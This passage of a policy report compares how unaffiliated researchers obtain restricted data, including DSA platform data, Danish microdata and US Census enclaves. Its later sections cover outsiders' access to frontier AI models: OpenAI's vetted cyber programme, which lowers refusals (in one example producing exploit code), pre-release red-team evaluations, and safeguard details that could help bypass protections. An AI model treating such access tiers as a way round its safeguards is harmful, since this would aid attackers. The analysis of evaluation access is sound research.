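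X judged the project, as the argument from purpose recommends, but set an almost impossible standard, rejecting researchers who couldn't prove beyond doubt that they would use the data only to study systemic risks. Netzpolitik's *Digital Services Act* (2026), a German article on the decision, reports that the Commission objected to this standard, comparing it to making researchers show that flour, butter and eggs can make only one kind of cake. The Commission also rejected attempts to make access depend on payment, institutional affiliation or a location in the EU, and treated delays of more than two months as unlawful.

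The Commission also confirmed that researchers who meet the conditions can collect public data automatically, known as scraping, without asking the platform first. This may be the most useful part of the decision for an independent researcher, because she doesn't have to persuade a reviewer. She would still have to be sure she met the conditions, and a dispute with a large company could be expensive.

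Democracy Reporting International, a civil society group that studies elections, went to court twice to win a little over four months of access to X's data. It sued X in 2024 over data on German elections and lost because the court thought it had waited too long to ask for an urgent order. In a later case, a Berlin court ordered X on 17 February 2026 to provide public data until 30 June for research ahead of the Hungarian elections. Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering (2026), who took part in the work behind this, describe it in *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*. The group had help from the Society for Civil Rights, a nonprofit in Berlin. A freelancer who met the conditions could claim the same right, but she would struggle to enforce it without similar help.

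Less is known about journalists. The 4.7% figure doesn't separate them from academics or civil society groups. A reporter at a commercial newspaper might also have trouble showing independence from commercial interests. Some newsrooms have bypassed the platforms by asking users for data. Stravato Emes gives the example of The Markup, an American newsroom whose Citizen Browser project did this before the Digital Services Act. Users can also request their own records from a platform and pass them on, but she reports that TikTok's exports often contain links instead of videos, and that the links later expire.

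Getting access doesn't guarantee good data either. Stravato Emes cites research that found platforms' official tools for researchers left out about half of the content Instagram showed users on its Explore feed and a quarter of the videos on TikTok's For You feed.

The record for non-public data is much shorter. Most of the largest platforms have their European base in Ireland, so most applications end up with the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. Some time after February 2026, the law firm Matheson noted in *Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act* that the regulator had not yet ordered any platform to hand over data and had reportedly rejected one application. There seems to be no later public count, so it is impossible to say how often applicants with an institution succeed, or how many people the affiliation condition has put off.

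Applicants affiliated with a university face obstacles too. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025), a paper by an international group of academics, found significant legal, technical and organisational barriers. For example, according to the Weizenbaum Institute's paper, researchers have to request specific data without knowing what the platform collects.

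### The same proposal from two people

Suppose that in 2030 a professor in Lisbon wants to know whether more teenagers go into hospital with eating disorders when a video platform recommends more videos about extreme dieting. She needs hospital admissions by district and month, and the platform's internal figures on how often it recommended such videos in each district. A retired epidemiologist in the same city submits an identical proposal.

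The professor and the epidemiologist can both apply for the hospital records. The access body would judge them by the same criteria, and both should pass the test of expertise. They would work in the same kind of enclave and face the same limits on fines. The professor might pay a lower fee and get her permit sooner, because the preamble to the health data regulation lets access bodies with limited resources put public institutions ahead of private entities. The epidemiologist would probably still get the records eventually.

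The professor could apply for the platform's figures as a vetted researcher. The epidemiologist would fail the affiliation condition, however well she had designed the study. She could use Article 40(12) to count public dieting videos, but not to find out which ones the platform had recommended to teenagers.

The sensitivity of the data doesn't explain this result, since the hospital records describe individual teenagers' illnesses, while the platform's figures are totals for whole districts. Fear of commercial spying doesn't explain it well either, because the Digital Services Act separately requires independence from commercial interests.

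A better explanation is that vetted researchers sometimes receive a copy of the data, whereas users of European health data never receive a copy of anyone's personal records. If there is a copy to look after, it helps to have an organisation that will still exist in ten years. But that reason would justify an affiliation condition only when the platform sends the data out. If the regulator required the epidemiologist to work in an enclave, or if she needed only totals by district, the case for turning her away would be much weaker.

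### Hidden purposes

A purpose statement is easy to write, and Bryan Pesta, the Cleveland State professor, wrote three that NIH accepted. The preamble to the health data regulation suggests that applicants should declare, where relevant, that their research doesn't risk stigmatising a group. An applicant willing to mislead NIH about studying race and intelligence would presumably make that declaration too.

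Supporters of project review can reply that a professor can lie as easily as a freelancer, and that people may be more inclined to believe the professor. They can also point out that European access bodies must publish applications soon after receiving them, and that users must publish their results within 18 months of finishing. Scientists elsewhere could compare the results with the application and complain, much as scientists outside Cleveland State complained about Pesta's paper. If a complaint was justified, the access body could stop the analysis at once, but it could not recall a misleading table that had already left the enclave.

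Involving an institution also has an advantage, since an employer may know things that a reviewer doesn't, as Cleveland State did from Pesta's sabbatical request, though it made no use of that knowledge. The retired epidemiologist has no employer with a second account of her plans to compare with her application.

### Too few reviewers and too little money

Reviewers' time is a more serious difficulty. An official can check an employment contract in a few minutes, but an expert needs much longer to decide whether a study of eating disorders requires ten years of hospital records. In *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, Coimisiún na Meán already expects a high volume of applications from affiliated researchers. It encourages those based in the EU to apply through the regulator in their research organisation's country, and that regulator makes an initial assessment. If anyone could apply, reviewers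 would have more proposals to read, including some hopeless ones.

Fees could pay for more reviewers and discourage people who aren't serious, but they would also discourage the epidemiologist, who has no grant to cover them. An access body could do a short, free check first and charge for a full assessment only if the proposal looked sound. It could then reduce the fee for individuals, since university researchers and very small businesses are only examples of who may get a discount. The discount would cost little if few individuals applied, but nobody knows how many would.

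Reviewers may also use their discretion badly. X had a reason to refuse researchers and could nearly always find something wrong with a project. An affiliation is harder to dispute because an applicant can prove it with a document. The health data regulation reduces this risk by giving the decision to a public body that has no stake in hiding the data and must publish its reasons.

The regulation does less to prevent delay. An access body has three months to decide on a complete application and can take three more if it needs them. But a missed deadline doesn't count as approval, so an understaffed body could keep the epidemiologist waiting without refusing her. She could complain, but her complaint would go to an access body, and going to court would probably cost more than the data.

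## The case for lending an institution to the unaffiliated

Supporters of lending an institution to unaffiliated researchers accept that a data holder needs an organisation to hold responsible, but they don't think it has to be the researcher's ordinary employer. They think data holders should keep requiring an institutional signature and make it possible for more people to obtain one. For example, a retired epidemiologist who can't apply for data in her own name could look for an institution willing to sign for her.

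Data holders could adopt this reform easily, because they could keep their existing committees, contracts and penalties. The host institution would do the extra work of vetting an unusual applicant. Hosts would be hard to find, however, since a university gains little from signing for a stranger and could lose access to data its own staff need.

### Denmark's authorised institutions

Denmark has the most developed version of this arrangement. Its national statistical office, Statistics Denmark, holds linked records on the whole population, including people's jobs, incomes and prescriptions. Researchers connect remotely to an enclave, but only through institutions the office has authorised. Statistics Denmark's *The Danish System for Access to Micro Data* (2014) rules out authorising individuals, on the grounds that penalties would have limited effect on anything less than a permanent group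 with a head and several researchers. Foreign institutions can't get authorisation either, because the office can't effectively enforce a contract abroad.

A foreign researcher can still get access if a Danish institution takes responsibility for her. Suppose a freelance statistician in Lisbon wants to study Danish wages and persuades a university in Aarhus to host her. Under the affiliation agreement in Statistics Denmark's *Rules for data safety under the microdata scheme* (2022), a manager at the university approves her and takes responsibility for her compliance. The university must teach her the rules, appoint a contact person to handle her dealings with Statistics Denmark, and pay her invoices, though it could presumably ask her to reimburse it. She also signs a user agreement. According to Statistics Denmark's *Access to data*, she must pass a test before she sees any data, and someone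 at the university must sign the contract for her project.

The agreement doesn't appear to require users to be employed, at the university or anywhere else. It also covers Danish users, so a retired epidemiologist in Copenhagen could probably get access through her old department.

A researcher's location may matter. Instructions from Statistics Denmark (June 2018) required connections from abroad to run through the host, for example through a server at the university. CBS, the Dutch statistical office, allows logins only from the European Economic Area and countries whose data protection the European Commission considers adequate (*From which countries is it allowed to log in*). A Dutch host couldn't help a researcher anywhere else unless she travelled to one of those countries.

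The Danish host takes a serious risk. If the statistician removes individual records from the enclave, Statistics Denmark immediately closes every project owned by the institution that owns her project. The closure normally lasts at least a month, even if the breach was an accident. If she was deliberately trying to identify someone, the closure lasts three months and she loses access permanently. Statistics Denmark is more lenient when the user or the host reports the breach, and its *Rules for working with microdata* requires users to notify both Statistics Denmark and their host.

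A host can do a good deal to avoid this. The office advises hosts to limit who may export results, check exports where necessary, and remove users who no longer need access. Many of the breaches it describes were careless. One user ignored a warning that a program contained personal numbers, and another, facing a deadline, borrowed a colleague's login. Training might have prevented both. SDCA, a diabetes centre in Aarhus, already acts as a host. Its *Onboarding to Statistics Denmark* promises new users a short introduction to data security and help with logging on for the first time.

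According to *Improving access to microdata for researchers* (2025), a conference abstract, the Danish scheme has more than 500 authorised institutions and 4,000 active users. The abstract doesn't count employees and guests separately, so it is unclear how many people without an employer have used the scheme.

The two epidemiologists who founded a nonprofit would have trouble getting it authorised as an institution. Statistics Denmark's *Authorisation of institutions* requires a head of staff and at least three experienced researchers or analysts, and a private group must be at least a year old. If they found neither a host institution nor more colleagues, they could pay Statistics Denmark's consultants to do the analysis.

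### Sworn status at the US Census Bureau

The US Census Bureau itself acts as a kind of host, giving researchers access to confidential data in secure rooms called Federal Statistical Research Data Centers. The Congressional Research Service's *Census Bureau Data* describes these centers as intended for members of the public. A researcher must have an approved project, give her fingerprints, and pass a background investigation. She then receives "Special Sworn Status", which subjects her to the same penalties as a Census employee for disclosing confidential information: up to five years in prison, a fine of up to $250,000, or both.

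Virginia Tech's *Restricted Microdata Program*, which describes the centre at Georgetown University, calls sworn researchers unpaid Census employees. ARDC, the centre in Atlanta, seems to contradict this in a fact sheet, which warns outside researchers that they are not employees or agents of the United States and are liable for their own negligence. The first description probably refers to a sworn researcher's duty to keep secrets, which is the same as an employee's, and the second to her liability, which the government doesn't cover.

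The bureau therefore does several of the five jobs a university would otherwise do. Its background investigation should establish who she is much better than an email address could. It supplies the secure computers, and at Georgetown a Census employee on site enforces the security rules. It can also revoke her status, and she takes the legal responsibility herself.

It is less clear whether someone with no institution can get a seat. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Research Proposal Guidelines* (2026) invites proposals from "persons", and the invitation does not mention an employer. But the bureau runs the centres with partner organisations, which may charge outside researchers for access. The bureau's *FSRDC Network Fees* also lists charges for data from the National Center for Health Statistics: at least $3,000 for a project, and possibly $1,800 for the application for sworn status. The retired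 epidemiologist could owe $4,800 before she paid the centre anything. Approval can take 12 to 24 weeks, or longer if she needs permission from a state government.

Foreign researchers face stricter rules in the United States than in Denmark. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Restricted-Use Data Application Process* forbids all work from overseas and suspends anyone who works abroad for three months or more, whatever their affiliation. Applicants must also have lived in the United States for three of the past five years. The difference makes sense, because Denmark can penalise the host institution when a guest is abroad, while the Census Bureau relies on being able to prosecute the researcher.

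### Honorary posts and independent institutes

An honorary or visiting post is probably the easiest affiliation for a retired professor to get. It costs the university little and may include an email address and some use of the computers. The university can also ask her to sign a contract. The *Draft Term of Responsibility and Confidentiality of the Researcher/Student* (2024) from Iscte, a university in Lisbon, is for students and for researchers without an employment contract, who promise to follow the law and the university's guidelines on personal data. Such an agreement gives the university terms it can enforce against a guest it can't dismiss.

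An honorary post could be enough for UK Biobank but not for NIH, which requires applicants to be permanent employees. Such posts help people who already have university contacts much more than they help self-taught analysts. There seems to be no count of how many people have obtained restricted data this way.

The self-taught analyst might instead join an institute for independent scholars, such as the Ronin Institute for Independent Scholarship 2.0 (RIIS 2.0), a California nonprofit founded in April 2025. It admits people who have the equivalent of a year at university and are actively pursuing scholarship. For $100 a year, members can name the institute on their papers and use one of its email addresses.

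That address might get the analyst past a check of email domains, but it would come with little institutional backing. Under RIIS 2.0's *Affiliation Agreement* (2026), membership isn't employment, and the institute doesn't sponsor, supervise or review anyone's research. Members may not claim that it has. Volunteers run the institute, and it doesn't currently manage grants as a routine service. An officer who attested to NIH that the analyst was a permanent senior employee would be making a false statement. RIIS 2.0 is open about these limits and doesn't offer to sign for restricted data.

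Its predecessor, the original Ronin Institute, founded in New Jersey in 2012, did more. It was developing its own ethics review, according to its *Human Subjects Research policy*. It also handled National Science Foundation grants, according to *RI grant funding, summary financials and closing accounts* (PDM, 2025), a post on a mailing list for independent scholars. Cause IQ, a website that compiles data on nonprofits, lists 11 employees in 2023 and total assets of $165,301. The institute spent about $46,000 more than it received that year, and it dissolved in September 2024.

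If the original institute had signed for a dozen scholars with downloaded genomes, no signing official would have remained after it dissolved to confirm that they had destroyed the data. The institute had also shut down its email. Universities close too, but rarely. A data holder that wanted to accept small hosts could ask each one to name a successor, or to keep the data on a server that someone else would take over.

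Another institute, the Institute for Globally Distributed Open Research and Education (IGDORE), has a rule that could conflict with the terms for using restricted data. Rebecca Willén founded IGDORE in 2016, as she explains in the Ronin Institute's *Better Know a Ronin Scholar*. Its *Code of Research Conduct* requires members to provide their data promptly to anyone who needs them to verify a publication. A member who did this with NIH data would break NIH's terms. IGDORE probably allows exceptions, since it elsewhere supports sharing data "when possible", but a host for restricted data would have to put the exception in writing.

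### Whether a fiscal sponsor could satisfy NIH

A fiscal sponsor is a registered charity that receives and manages money for a project with no legal entity of its own. Some sponsors only pass on grants, while others take the project in and employ its staff. Only the second kind could plausibly meet NIH's rule.

NIH requires a signing official who can bind the "institution or corporation", so the host doesn't have to be a university. A sponsor could hire the retired epidemiologist on a permanent contract as a senior researcher. The sponsor's director could sign, and its head of IT could take the third role. On a strict reading of NIH's oversight condition, the sponsor would also have to find her an assistant.

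Alternatively, the sponsor could employ one senior scientist to submit every request and supervise the guests as her staff. The guests would have to work inside the organisation, because outside collaborators need their own eligible posts and signing officials. They would be in much the same position as postdocs, with their projects in the senior scientist's name.

The cost of security is the best argument for sharing a host. On CASC's figures, twenty researchers splitting the cost of a large institution's self-assessment would each pay a little over $800 a year, while a small group on its own would pay about $12,400. Both figures exclude secure computers and the staff to run them.

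Salaries are harder to share, because a researcher with no grant can't fund a permanent job, and a sponsor that paid her for an hour a month might satisfy NIH's wording while having almost none of the control over her that NIH expects an employer to have.

Some data holders would reject many sponsors anyway. Databrary, a repository of research videos, accepts authorisation only from academic, research, government or health organisations that have or use an ethics board, according to its *Institutions*. A charity that mostly sponsors arts projects would fail, but one that specialised in research might pass. For example, IBHRI offers independent researchers in behavioural health and the social sciences the use of a commercial ethics board and an official who writes letters for their grant applications, according to its *Become a Research Affiliate*. That is close to what a data holder wants,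 though the letters are for funders. There seems to be no public example of a fiscal sponsor signing for restricted data, so nobody knows how NIH would respond.

### A signature without supervision

The main objection is that a host may supply its name and nothing else. Cleveland State signed for Bryan Pesta's project but had no authority over his collaborator John Fuerst. A host that signed for dozens of strangers could repeat this problem many times. If it depended on their fees, it would also lose money whenever it turned someone away.

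Defenders of hosting can reply that a host that dealt only with restricted data might supervise better than a university's grants office. It could interview each guest, compare the data request with what the guest had told funders, and read every table before it left the enclave.

The host would need a reason to do all this, and Denmark's penalties provide one. If one guest's breach stopped the work of the other nineteen, the host would choose its guests carefully, and the guests might watch each other. But this is harsh on the nineteen. It could also make hosts so cautious that they accepted only people they already knew, such as the retired professor, and turned away the self-taught analyst.

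Insurance could cover some of the host's costs after a breach, such as an investigation or legal advice, and an insurer might require sensible checks before selling a policy. Insurance couldn't restore the host's access or recover a copied file. A fully insured host might worry less about breaches, so the host should still pay part of the bill. It is uncertain whether any insurer would sell this cover at a price that independent researchers could afford.

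The case for specialised hosting is much stronger for data in an enclave than for downloaded data. A host can't monitor a laptop in a guest's home any better than NIH can. It could keep the downloaded copy on its own servers and let guests work there, but then it would be running an enclave, and the data holder might do better to run one itself and admit the guests directly.

### What a guest can afford to criticise

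A researcher who depends on a host may hesitate to annoy it. The retired epidemiologist wants to check a published result, and the department best able to host her may well employ the person who published it. Even a department with no stake in the result might not want to risk its other projects for a guest whose paper could embarrass a ministry that funds the department. A tenured professor has some protection against this pressure, but a guest loses her affiliation if the host declines to renew it.

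Independent institutes have fewer interests to protect, but they can also remove members. RIIS 2.0 can end a membership for conduct "detrimental to the Institute's mission and values", a phrase broad enough to worry a member who publishes something unpopular. Members have some protection because they elect the council that decides, and they can appeal to a separate panel on limited grounds.

When the data holder is also the host, the researcher may criticise the organisation that lets her in. FSRDC's *The Researcher Handbook* (2026) requires some projects to benefit the Census Bureau's data programmes. A study that found errors in the bureau's data could reasonably count as a benefit, but the bureau would be judging a proposal to find fault with its own work. In Denmark, the 2014 agreement required researchers to submit their publications to Statistics Denmark for scrutiny, perhaps only to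 protect confidentiality. The 2022 version lets the office receive publications only for information.

A choice of hosts would help. If one institution in Denmark refuses a researcher, she can try hundreds of others, although most may have no interest in her subject. Data holders could also require hosts to take guests for a fixed term, and to withdraw early only if the guest breaks the data rules or doesn't pay the fees. The epidemiologist could then finish her study even if her host disliked the result.

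## What AI developers and institutes ask of outside researchers

Outsiders who want to test AI models have to deal with each company separately. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, says there is no shared international standard for giving them access and describes companies' decisions about access as ad hoc.

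Even so, some arrangements resemble those for research data. OpenAI approves some individuals after checking their identity, somewhat as Britain accredits statisticians. It offers its most permissive models only to organisations, and it signs contracts with testers it has chosen.

### Identity checks for individuals

OpenAI's models ordinarily refuse some requests that could help a hacker. These refusals also hinder people who look for security flaws to fix them. In February 2026 OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, now called Daybreak, which reduces refusals for approved users.

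OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) uses a published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites, to show how approval changed the help users could get in May. Without approval, the ordinary model refused to write code that exploited the flaw and offered safer help. For an approved user, the same model wrote the code and a deliberately vulnerable program to test it on, but wouldn't attack a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive model for a smaller group, built a tool for attacking the live site and tried it on the vulnerable program.

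In April 2026, OpenAI announced in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* that it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. These figures were the intended scale, not a count of people approved. Individuals could verify their identity on a website, while companies had to ask their OpenAI representative, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*.

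The conditions for individuals have since become stricter. OpenAI now requires an applicant to be at least 18, pay for an eligible plan, verify her identity and protect her account with a physical security key. Existing users had until 1 October 2026 to comply. Unlike an institutional email address, the key makes it much harder for someone else to use her account. But if she loses her keys and recovery codes, she may lose the account permanently.

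Meeting these conditions doesn't guarantee approval, because OpenAI also considers the risks, the intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". In April it had promised "clear, objective criteria" and said it didn't want to decide centrally who gets to defend themselves. Unlike the result of an identity check, an applicant's value to the ecosystem is a matter of opinion, and a freelancer with no well-known clients might find it hard to prove.

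An applicant who fails verification gets a notice, and OpenAI tells her to follow the notice's instructions and review the requirements. It is unclear whether the notice gives the actual reason she failed. A European health data access body, by contrast, will have to give and publish its reasons for a refusal.

Nationality and location seem to matter less than they do for much of the research data. OpenAI's *Why can't I sign up due to "unsupported country"?* lists the places where people can use its services, which include Afghanistan and Burundi but not Belarus. The list covers ordinary accounts, so living in a listed country doesn't mean Daybreak will accept someone.

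### An organisation for the most permissive models

When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6-Cyber, it divided the programme into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*. Blue is for defensive work such as reviewing code and analysing malicious software. Red also covers authorised attacks, such as when a bank hires someone to break into its systems, and includes models that OpenAI trained specifically for cybersecurity.

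Individuals can apply only for Blue. Red is for approved businesses and other organisations. OpenAI says a few individuals may be given Red as an exception, but nobody can apply for one. In April, anyone already in the programme could express interest in the top tier, and OpenAI named researchers among the people it would vet for GPT-5.4-Cyber. Independent testers have therefore lost a route that seemed open a few months earlier.

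OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, its first model with "critical" cybersecurity capability, on 3 September 2026, starting with Daybreak customers (Constellation Research, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). An individual with Blue approval can use Astra, but that approval does not reduce its refusals. Organisations with Red approval can get fewer refusals and can extend this to staff who have only Blue access. For the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, those staff also need Red access. An individual's approval still reduces refusals on some less capable models, including GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

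OpenAI requires separate approval for its specialist model GPT-6 Cyber, even for organisations that already have Red. OpenAI must also verify the organisation's security setup. Requests sent directly to the model have to come from internet addresses that the organisation has registered.

OpenAI probably requires an organisation because a stronger model could do more damage if misused. But the organisation has only a small role in the application. Any employee can start one, and an administrator of the company's account must approve and submit it. This approval resembles the signature of NIH's signing official, but OpenAI doesn't specify the administrator's rank or authority to bind the company, and doesn't appear to forbid administrators from applying for their own use. It also doesn't publish a minimum organisation size.

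The organisations OpenAI has named are mostly large. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) lists 17 early participants, all companies, including JPMorgan Chase, NVIDIA and Cisco. OpenAI also set aside $10 million in credits for using its models. Teams with a record of fixing security flaws can apply for these credits, and some of the first grants went to much smaller security firms.

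Daybreak is better suited to defending computer systems than to studying AI. Users may test only systems they own or have permission to test, and they can't pass their access to anyone else. A researcher measuring how well Astra can hack could build her own practice network, which might satisfy the first condition. But her purpose would be to study the model, and it is unclear whether OpenAI would count that as defensive work. Hurel and colleagues also point out that the programme covers only cybersecurity tests.

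### Anthropic's partners and the government institutes

Anthropic took a more restrictive approach with its Claude Mythos Preview model. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that about 40 organisations were getting the model in April 2026, and contrasted this with OpenAI's plan to verify thousands of people. A small group is easier to monitor, but it also means that a researcher's access depends less on her qualifications than on whether she works for one of the 40 organisations.

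Anthropic also lets selected outsiders test models before release. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive people, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most tests of this kind. In less than a week, a team can rerun its existing tests but has little time to design new ones.

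Government institutes get some of the deepest access. The UK institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, by Hurel and colleagues' count. In April 2026 OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to the UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so that they could test its abilities and safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic have also given the two institutes details of how the companies' safeguards work, including known weaknesses. Companies would have good reason to keep these details from the public, since people could use them to get round the safeguards.

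An institute with this access could in principle share it with outside researchers, as the US Census Bureau does by granting them sworn status. The institute would have to vet them, supply secure computers, and presumably get the company's consent. The company might refuse if it trusts the government institute but not the outside researchers.

### Contracts for chosen testers

OpenAI also pays outsiders to examine models before release. The company's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes inviting these assessors and mentions no way to apply. Most of the assessors it names are organisations, such as METR, a nonprofit that measures how long and difficult a task an AI system can complete. But the contract extracts OpenAI published call the other party a "supplier" and don't require the supplier to be an organisation.

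For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI invited a panel of individual biology experts to test their own scenarios on a "helpful-only" model, which answers any request, however harmful. The experts scored how much the model would help someone like themselves and how much it would help a novice, and OpenAI included the scores in its assessment before launch. These experts probably saw more dangerous answers than most outside researchers ever will. OpenAI selected them for their knowledge of biology and doesn't say whether they also needed an employer.

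The assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish, checking for confidential information and factual accuracy. Unlike ONS, which checks results to protect the people in the data, OpenAI is checking a judgement of its own product.

The contract terms matter most when a result is embarrassing. In one extract, OpenAI's confidential information includes the outputs of any model, or version of a model, that isn't public when the assessor wants to publish. Releasing a model would remove that ground for confidentiality, but a helpful-only version may never be released. An assessor could therefore be free to describe how the public model behaves and still need permission to quote the more dangerous helpful-only version. Another extract lifts confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets.

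These terms are not evidence that OpenAI has suppressed anything. METR, Apollo Research and the security firm Irregular have all published reports after its review. OpenAI also offers to pay every assessor, whatever the result, and some decline the money. Outsiders still can't easily learn what a review removed, because the assessor has promised not to tell them.

### The safe-harbour proposal

Researchers objected to this kind of selection well before Daybreak existed. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues argued that companies' own access programmes were a poor substitute for independent research, partly because a company could favour people who suited its interests. They asked companies to promise not to sue, or close the accounts of, researchers who tested models in good faith. Such a promise would have protected a freelancer testing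 a public model even if no one had selected her beforehand.

Hurel and colleagues cite that paper and note that companies varied greatly at the time, with some giving outsiders almost no access to unreleased models. OpenAI has since made progress by opening a route for individuals and publishing some of its contract terms, but it still decides who gets access. Daybreak reduces refusals, but that does not guarantee that OpenAI won't take action against a critic's account.

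Hurel and colleagues' framework includes a safe harbour as a clause that companies could put in their contracts with evaluators. This would help testers who already have a contract, whereas the 2024 proposal was meant mainly for people without one.

### Using a model and seeing the test records

Most of these arrangements let people use a model, but checking a company's claims about its own tests often requires the test questions, the model's answers and the scoring method. Suppose a company reports that its model couldn't help a novice grow a virus. The model may lack the knowledge, the testers may have asked poor questions, or they may have left the safeguards on. An outsider with access to the model could run new tests, but would need the transcripts to find out what happened in the original ones.

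Daybreak offers no such records. OpenAI has shared some with its chosen assessors, in varying amounts. It once gave METR only an assurance that METR's findings didn't contradict OpenAI's internal results. For GPT-5, it gave assessors selected results and early versions of the model, and let several assessors read the model's written reasoning.

OpenAI's most extensive outside review was for gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and alter. OpenAI tested how dangerous the model could become if a malicious person retrained it. Few outsiders have the computers to repeat that experiment, so OpenAI invited assessors to review its methods and evidence instead. Over several weeks, it sent them records of individual test runs and details of the retraining, and their recommendations changed the final experiment. OpenAI recorded which recommendations it had adopted and explained why it had rejected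 the others. This kind of review needs little equipment, so a capable individual invited by OpenAI could do it about as well as a large organisation.

Companies have reasons to hold back full transcripts, which can contain dangerous biological information or show how to defeat a model's safeguards. Charnock and colleagues suggest removing sensitive details that the results don't depend on, having readers sign non-disclosure agreements, or sharing the riskiest reports only with evaluators who have strong security.

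Hurel and colleagues nevertheless rate evaluation data and results among the least risky things to share overall, alongside ordinary use of a model. They rate the risk of accidental exposure as high but the risk that someone would turn the material into a weapon as low. They call all their ratings indicative, and a general rating can't establish whether a transcript with working instructions for making a pathogen is safe to share. For many other records, though, the low overall rating suggests that companies could share more than they do.

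Outside evaluators sometimes have confidential material of their own to protect. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, developed the Virology Capabilities Test, which OpenAI lists among the independent evaluations of its models. If a company could see such questions in advance, it could train a model to answer or refuse them, and the score would mean little. OpenAI offers some assessors the option of having no copy of their prompts kept, which would help protect the questions. A researcher who wanted to repeat a restricted test exactly might therefore need permission from whoever wrote the questions to use them, and from the developer to use the version of the model that was tested.

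### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues wanted a common way to describe how much access an evaluator has. They consider separately what she can do with the model, what the company tells her about it, and how long she has. They combine these into three levels, each including everything in the level before.

| Level | What the evaluator can do with the model | What she learns about the company's own tests | Time |
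|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Question it, including versions with fewer safeguards, and read its reasoning | General statements about the results, including any that conflict | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Train it further on her own data and see how probable it rates each possible next word | A detailed description of the methods | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Inspect and change its internal calculations | Full reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

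Deeper access makes it easier to find dangerous abilities that a model doesn't show in ordinary use. A researcher who can only ask the model questions can try just a tiny share of the possible ones. Training the model further may bring out knowledge that its refusals had hidden.

The levels are partly an interpretation of the EU code, which requires "appropriate" access without defining it. Charnock and colleagues think AL1 is the minimum the code requires and that companies could offer AL2 today. They found no case of an outside evaluator being given full internal access to a closed model, so that part of AL3 remains a proposal. They relied on public information and acknowledge that companies may have given more access privately.

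Full transcripts come only at AL3, along with access to the model's internal calculations. That could be a problem for someone who only wants to check a published result, because she doesn't need the riskiest kind of model access. But Charnock and colleagues also say that a company can offer different levels on different dimensions, so it could let her read the transcripts without giving her any special access to the model.

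None of the levels requires the evaluator to belong to an institution. They protect the company through a non-disclosure agreement, screening, a temporary account that expires automatically, and perhaps a supervised reading room for the most sensitive papers. An unaffiliated individual could accept all of these, and the reading room would be much like an ONS Safe Room.

Charnock and colleagues also mention the risk that an established evaluator testing models for several companies could accidentally pass one company's secrets to another. A freelancer who works on one model at a time may be safer in that respect, though she has fewer colleagues to notice if she is careless.

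### What the RUSI framework asks of an evaluator

Hurel and colleagues consulted 39 experts, most of them in three workshops between October and December 2025. Google supported the project, and participants included people from AI companies, evaluators and security specialists. The framework describes how each kind of access could go wrong, from theft of the model to an account that someone forgot to close, and then lists precautions.

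The framework presupposes that a contract or memorandum of understanding already governs access. An evaluator would have to pass a security assessment before getting access. Its staff would go through screening and security training, and it would need policies for storing, sending and disposing of the model's answers. It would also have to report security incidents, destroy data when required, and tell the developer within a set number of hours of discovering that the model could do something dangerous.

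The company would have to supply most of the technical protection, such as environments that evaluators can't copy anything out of and passwords that expire automatically. This is sensible because the company owns the system and can secure it once for everybody. It also lowers the cost for small evaluators.

The framework is unclear about whether it covers individuals. It defines a third-party evaluation as the work of an organisation but elsewhere includes independent researchers. Most of its requirements would make sense for one person, who could pass a background check, encrypt her laptop and write a short policy on deleting transcripts. She would find it harder to show that someone else was checking that she followed the policy.

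The precautions also include little about discipline, the job that universities have the best record of doing for NIH. A company could end an evaluator's access and perhaps sue for breach of contract, but the framework does not require her to have an employer who could investigate or dismiss her. That omission may be reasonable for access that stays on the company's own machines, but it is more serious if she has memorised dangerous instructions from a transcript.

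## How the rules would treat AI safety researchers

Nobody has a good count of the AI safety researchers who work without an institution. The most detailed recent headcount, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), starts from a list of organisations, so it misses most people who don't belong to one. It estimates that about 600 full-time-equivalent staff do technical work, such as testing models, and about 500 work on policy, governance and advocacy. Only two of the 66 active entries on the technical list are named individuals.

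The list is more useful for small groups. Thirty-eight of the 66 entries have five people or fewer, and together they have 128 of the 604 technical staff. Ten have only one or two people, too few to fill the three roles on an NIH request. However, some small entries, such as a group of three at George Washington University and Meta's safety team of five, belong to large institutions that already have someone to sign.

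The figure for each organisation is an intuitive guess based on staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work. Commenters on the copy posted to the EA Forum, a discussion site, objected that the count misses researchers who don't describe their work as AI safety, and one suggested looking through Chinese research institutes. The lists don't give countries, so they can't be used to count the independent researchers in India or anywhere else.

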